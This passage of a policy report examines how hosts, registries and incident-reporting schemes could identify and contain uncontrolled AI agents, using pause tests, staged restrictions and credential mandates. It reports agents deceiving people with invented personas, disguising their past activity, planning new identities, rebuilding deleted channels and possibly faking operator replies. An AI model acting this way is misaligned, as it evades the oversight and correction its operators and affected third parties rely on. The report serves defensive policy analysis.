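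This precedent is encouraging about adoption. A few large mailbox providers could impose the rules on almost everyone, and Cloudflare and Akamai may have similar influence over websites. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, spread in much the same way. Chan and colleagues note that no central authority enforced it, but pressure from browsers and search engines gradually made it the norm.

Email authentication made it harder to impersonate a bank, but it did not show which senders were honest, because spammers register their own domains and sign their mail correctly. Mail filters judge honesty by the sender's reputation, which they build from the messages that millions of recipients mark as spam.

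Email filtering has two advantages that don't carry over to agents. An unsigned message stands out on a mail server because everything the server receives is email, whereas a web server receives requests from both people and programs. Email users can also mark messages as spam, but a website's owner can't mark agents as rogue, because the owner can see that an agent is a nuisance but not that its operator has vanished. A reputation system for agents would therefore learn to identify nuisances, many of which have an operator.

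### Should identification be compulsory?

Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption of credentials won't be enough. A merchant can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Dishonest agents will present false credentials unless the law punishes doing so. Some buyers and sellers want to stay anonymous, and some businesses would rather not ask who they're dealing with, because checks cost money and nobody can blame them for what they didn't know.

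They would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to hold a registered credential, and businesses to check it. A public register would store each A-corp's public keys and the limits on its agents' authority, such as a spending cap of $10,000. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm. A lighter version would apply only in fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

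A credential mandate would probably do more to cut rogue agents off from money and services than to find them. An agent without credentials would struggle to open an account, sell its services or rent a server, and Arbel and colleagues compare it to a person without a bank account. The mandate would have little effect on an agent that ran on a hijacked machine and needed no money, or on one that dealt with sellers in a country without the rule.

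Privacy is the most serious objection. An identity provider that confirms every delegation token can see where a person's agents go, and South and colleagues concede that this could create a single point of surveillance. Chan and colleagues add that websites could use an agent's identifier to track it, as they do with cookies, and that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind it. People who use an agent to research an illness or a hostile government have good reason to avoid being tracked or identified.

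Arbel and colleagues reply that a credential need not reveal its owner in ordinary use. A shop that accepts a credit card learns that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless a legal order requires disclosure. This arrangement protects people much less from a government that issues such orders freely than it does from shops.

Stronger protection is possible, but it limits what websites and investigators can do about a rogue agent. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose that a vetting organisation issue anonymous credentials. A website would learn that an agent had passed the vetting but not which agent it was, and could still limit how many requests each agent made. It could not block a particular agent or audit its behaviour. Under this early draft, if a vetted agent later went rogue, its credential would not help an investigator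 find the operator. Web Bot Auth makes a milder version of this trade-off, because Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company or a role and never an individual person.

Open-source developers object that compulsory identification favours large companies. A hobbyist who writes a harness has no compliance department, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people who run their own agents could be locked out of services or forced to use a commercial provider. South and colleagues answer that their tokens also work for self-hosted agents. Chan and colleagues also point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues HTTPS certificates to websites, as a model for issuing identifiers to self-run agents.

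Issuing credentials automatically would solve the hobbyist's problem, but it would make rogue agents harder to filter out. If anyone with a web domain can get a credential in a minute, so can an uncontrolled agent with a little money. Requiring a passport or a $100 fee would keep out more rogue agents, but it would also exclude many students, volunteers and people in poor countries. Their lawful agents would then remain without credentials, so a missing credential would be weaker evidence that an agent is rogue.

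This makes a general requirement hard to justify for now. A narrow one is easier to defend, and Chan and colleagues suggest starting with large payments and contact with strangers. Banks and telephone companies already identify many customers, so they could add a check on agents at modest cost. A student's agent could still read the web without a credential, but it could not move a large sum of money until someone had accepted responsibility for the agent.

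## How could a suspected instance be checked without cutting off lawful users?

A hosting company could ask the account holder to pause the suspected instance and, until that happens, restrict only the activity that drew the complaint. Hosts already investigate complaints, preserve records and suspend customers. But there seems to be no published procedure for finding out whether anyone controls an AI agent, so that part of the check would be new and untested.

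### One complaint, step by step

Suppose the plumber who received forty reminders about a paid invoice traces them to a rented server and complains to the company that owns it. The company's abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints about customers' machines, could take six steps.

| Step | Existing practice it draws on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Match the complaint to a customer | Ordinary abuse handling | Little |
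| Preserve records | Incident response; police preservation requests | An agreed list of what to keep about an agent |
| Contact the account holder | Abuse notices | A standard way to keep the agent out of the exchange |
| Ask who can stop the agent | Contact details on the account | A duty to name such a person |
| Ask that person to pause it | None for this purpose | The whole procedure |
| Restrict access in stages | Internet providers' quarantine of infected customers | Agreed thresholds for agents |

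The host should save its records before it contacts anyone, because the agent may read the message. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, has access to the mailbox where a notice would arrive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

The host can easily keep its own account, payment and login records. In the United States, police can require a provider to preserve such records for 90 days while they seek a court order. The agent's instructions and action log are on the customer's disk, along with other people's invoices. The host could copy the disk without reading it, and open the copy only with the customer's consent or a court order.

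Reaching the customer can be hard. According to a report Schneier quotes in *A Cyberattack Victim Notification Framework*, cloud companies warning the victims of attacks often have only one email address and don't know who the victim really is. Many recipients also mistake the warning for a scam. A phone call would be better, or a notice that the customer sees after logging in to the host's website in the usual way.

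The host should then ask who can stop the agent, because the account holder may be someone who only pays the bill. No general rule seems to require customers to name the person who can stop it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people will have to take responsibility for the agents they create and give tasks to.

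Finally, the abuse desk chooses a time, asks the bookkeeper to pause the agent for ten minutes then, and watches whether the server's outgoing connections stop and resume on schedule. The test works only if the agent would otherwise be busy. The invoice agent works only in the mornings, so it would seem to pass on any afternoon.

### Why a pause is better evidence than a reply

A host that accepts any plausible email as proof of a human operator might be corresponding with the suspected agent itself. The agent in the AISI incident invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. When challenged, the agent considered continuing under a new identity.

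Pausing the program at a chosen time requires control of the machine, which is closer to what the host needs to know. But an agent can often stop its own program, so it could pass the test if it learned the time. The host therefore has to give the time through a channel the agent can't reach, such as a phone call to a known person's number. If the agent opened the account itself, every contact detail may lead back to it, and the host would have to check a person's identity first.

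A genuine pause shows that someone can stop the agent, but not that they are watching it. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The host should also ask the bookkeeper to explain the forty reminders and fix what caused them.

The test covers one server, and it has to continue for some time after the pause. Scientific American reported that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the company deleted its agents' unauthorised message board and revoked their credentials, but the agents then built another board by a different method. A criminal who supervises an agent closely would also pass, because the test checks whether someone controls the agent, not what they use it for.

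### What silence means

The case of the forgotten agent shows why an operator's silence is weak evidence. The bookkeeper has changed jobs, so the host's email sits in an office mailbox that only the agent reads. A phone call to the right number would reach the bookkeeper, who would then shut the agent down. If someone had launched the agent and destroyed the login details, the host would see the same silence, but nobody could respond usefully. An attentive operator might also miss the email because of a holiday or a spam filter.

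To use invented numbers, suppose complaints have led a host to 1,000 agents, of which 100 have nobody in control, a far higher share than among agents in general. The host asks every account holder to pause their agent.

| Result | Uncontrolled agents (of 100) | Controlled agents (of 900) | Share with nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replies | 20 | 630 | 3% |
| Nobody replies | 80 | 270 | 23% |
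| Someone pauses the agent as asked | 1 | 540 | 0.2% |
| Nobody pauses it | 99 | 360 | 22% |

The pause test is much better at clearing lawful users than at identifying rogue agents. An agent that passes is almost certainly under someone's control, but so are most of the agents that fail. A host that suspended every agent that failed would cut off 360 controlled agents to stop 99 uncontrolled ones.

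### Restricting access in stages

Some internet providers already restrict customers with infected devices without disconnecting them completely. They move the customer's connection into a "walled garden", which blocks most websites and shows a warning page explaining how to remove the infection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a European provider whose quarantined customers could still reach 41 sites, including webmail and online banking. Customers could end the quarantine immediately by filling in a form saying what they had done, but they lost this option after two further quarantines within 30 days.

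A host could adapt the idea for agents by requiring a successful pause instead of a form, since an agent could fill in a form. The deadlines here are only illustrations.

1. After a credible complaint, the host limits the activity concerned, for example to ten outgoing emails a day.
2. If nobody pauses the agent within three days, the host blocks all outgoing connections except a short list of necessary services. The customer can still log in.
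3. After two weeks, the host stops the server but keeps the disk.
4. After a further 90 days and several more notices, the host deletes the disk.

The host has to apply these limits in its own network, because an agent with full control of the server could undo any settings there. If the agent is breaking into other machines, the host should isolate the server at once and investigate afterwards, as AISI did with its own machines.

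In the plumber's case, the email limit ends most of the nuisance on the first day. If the bookkeeper answers the phone, pauses the agent and fixes the fault, the host can lift the limit. More likely, the bookkeeper is embarrassed and closes the account. If nobody can find the bookkeeper, the server stops after two weeks with the firm's invoices intact. The host can make a reasonable decision about the server even if it never learns whether the agent was rogue.

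### Hijacked devices

When an agent runs on a hijacked device, the owner can confirm that the agent is unwanted, so nobody has to demonstrate control before removing it. A customer whose rented server has been broken into can do the same, and can also let the host inspect the disk, which removes most of the privacy problem.

The best evidence on cleaning up such devices comes from infections with Mirai, malware that hijacks cameras, routers and other connected devices. Çetin and colleagues worked with the European provider on a randomised trial between November 2017 and April 2018. They assigned infected customers to quarantine with a warning, an email warning alone, or a control group that heard nothing for 14 days.

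| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and warning | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The trial was well designed but small. The comparison between 92 and 74 per cent is based on only 83 of the study's 220 customers, and 97 of the others came from an earlier stage without random assignment. About three quarantined customers were still infected, against eleven in the control group. The difference of 18 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 34 points. Quarantine probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

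A device that stopped showing signs of infection might still be infected, so the researchers watched for another 21 days and counted any customer who reappeared in the infection data as still infected. But quarantine both blocked the connection and gave customers a warning that was hard to ignore, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Email had no detectable effect, though with 40 people in the group, the trial could have missed a modest one.

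La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) presents the Mirai result as encouraging for defence against the self-copying models that Anthropic studied on TV boxes. The comparison is useful, but Mirai is unusually easy to remove because restarting the device erases it, which probably explains much of the recovery in the control group. An agent that saved its weights on the device and set itself to start automatically would survive a restart.

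Owners may then need more help than a warning page gives. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues observed 17 customers trying to clean an infected device, and *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that only four completed every step. Some customers in the Mirai study ran antivirus software on a PC when the infection was in another device.

A provider can also quarantine only the infections that someone reports. The provider relied on a daily list from one monitoring organisation, which detected only about a tenth as many infected addresses as the researchers' main sensors did.

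### Who pays for a wrong decision

Restricting a lawful agent mostly harms the host's customer. The bookkeeper's firm might get its payments late, or a clinic could lose its appointment system for a day. Leaving a rogue agent running mostly harms people who have no contract with the host, such as the plumber or the owner of the next machine the agent breaks into.

A simple rule weighs the two errors. Let *p* be the chance that nobody controls the agent, *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent if so, and *L* the loss it would cause a lawful user. The restriction is worthwhile when

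**p × H > (1 − p) × L**

In the invented example, 23 per cent of the agents whose owners didn't reply had nobody in control. Restricting an agent because its owner didn't reply would therefore be justified only if *H* were more than about 3.4 times *L*. An email limit easily passes this test because it does very little harm to most lawful users. Stopping a clinic's server might not pass unless the agent was doing serious damage. The rule leaves out the harm that a controlled agent can do, and counting it would strengthen the case for a restriction.

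The host's own costs don't follow this rule. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) notes that infected customers do an internet provider no direct harm, while notifying them and helping them clean up can be expensive. It cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10 per cent of infected customers, although they claimed to notify all. The provider in the Mirai study never quarantined business customers, and customers of its cheaper brand received at most an email.

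A company that rents out servers for a few dollars a month might make the opposite mistake and suspend everyone who draws a complaint, because a phone call to the customer could cost more than the month's profit. This would be especially unfair where rogue agents are rare. A small charge on every account could pay for checks, but lawful customers would still be paying for a problem they didn't cause.

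### A proposal to share incident reports

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduces the draft for this system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports and look for recurring failures. SAFE is modelled on a confidential NASA system for reporting aviation safety problems.

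According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that accesses another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", which avoids the argument over whether an agent that cheats on a test has gone rogue.

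Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

A SAFE member whose agent had broken into a host's servers would have to tell the host. SAFE might also draw on failures at many companies to publish detection rules and incident-response guidance that hosts could use. Cloud providers could join, so a host could contribute its own cases.

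But the proposal does not describe a service where a host could look up who controls a suspicious server. Even a report about the right agent could arrive days after the complaint. If an agent has no operator, only a victim or a host could report it. The plumber's forty reminders probably wouldn't be reportable, because the agent had permission to use the mailbox.

Members would also have to preserve an agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the harness, which handles everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. With a privately run open-weight model, however, the harness is on the customer's server, and joining SAFE would not give a host the right to inspect it.

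Participation is another weakness, since OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios reports that SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. In the aviation system, by contrast, the US regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia.

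Bollinger and colleagues recommend that cloud and model companies share data with independent monitors. This could help a host connect a complaint about one server with similar activity elsewhere, but nobody has yet done it on the scale they propose.

US reporting laws give hosts little help. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, so it would not apply to an agent that someone else had downloaded and forgotten.
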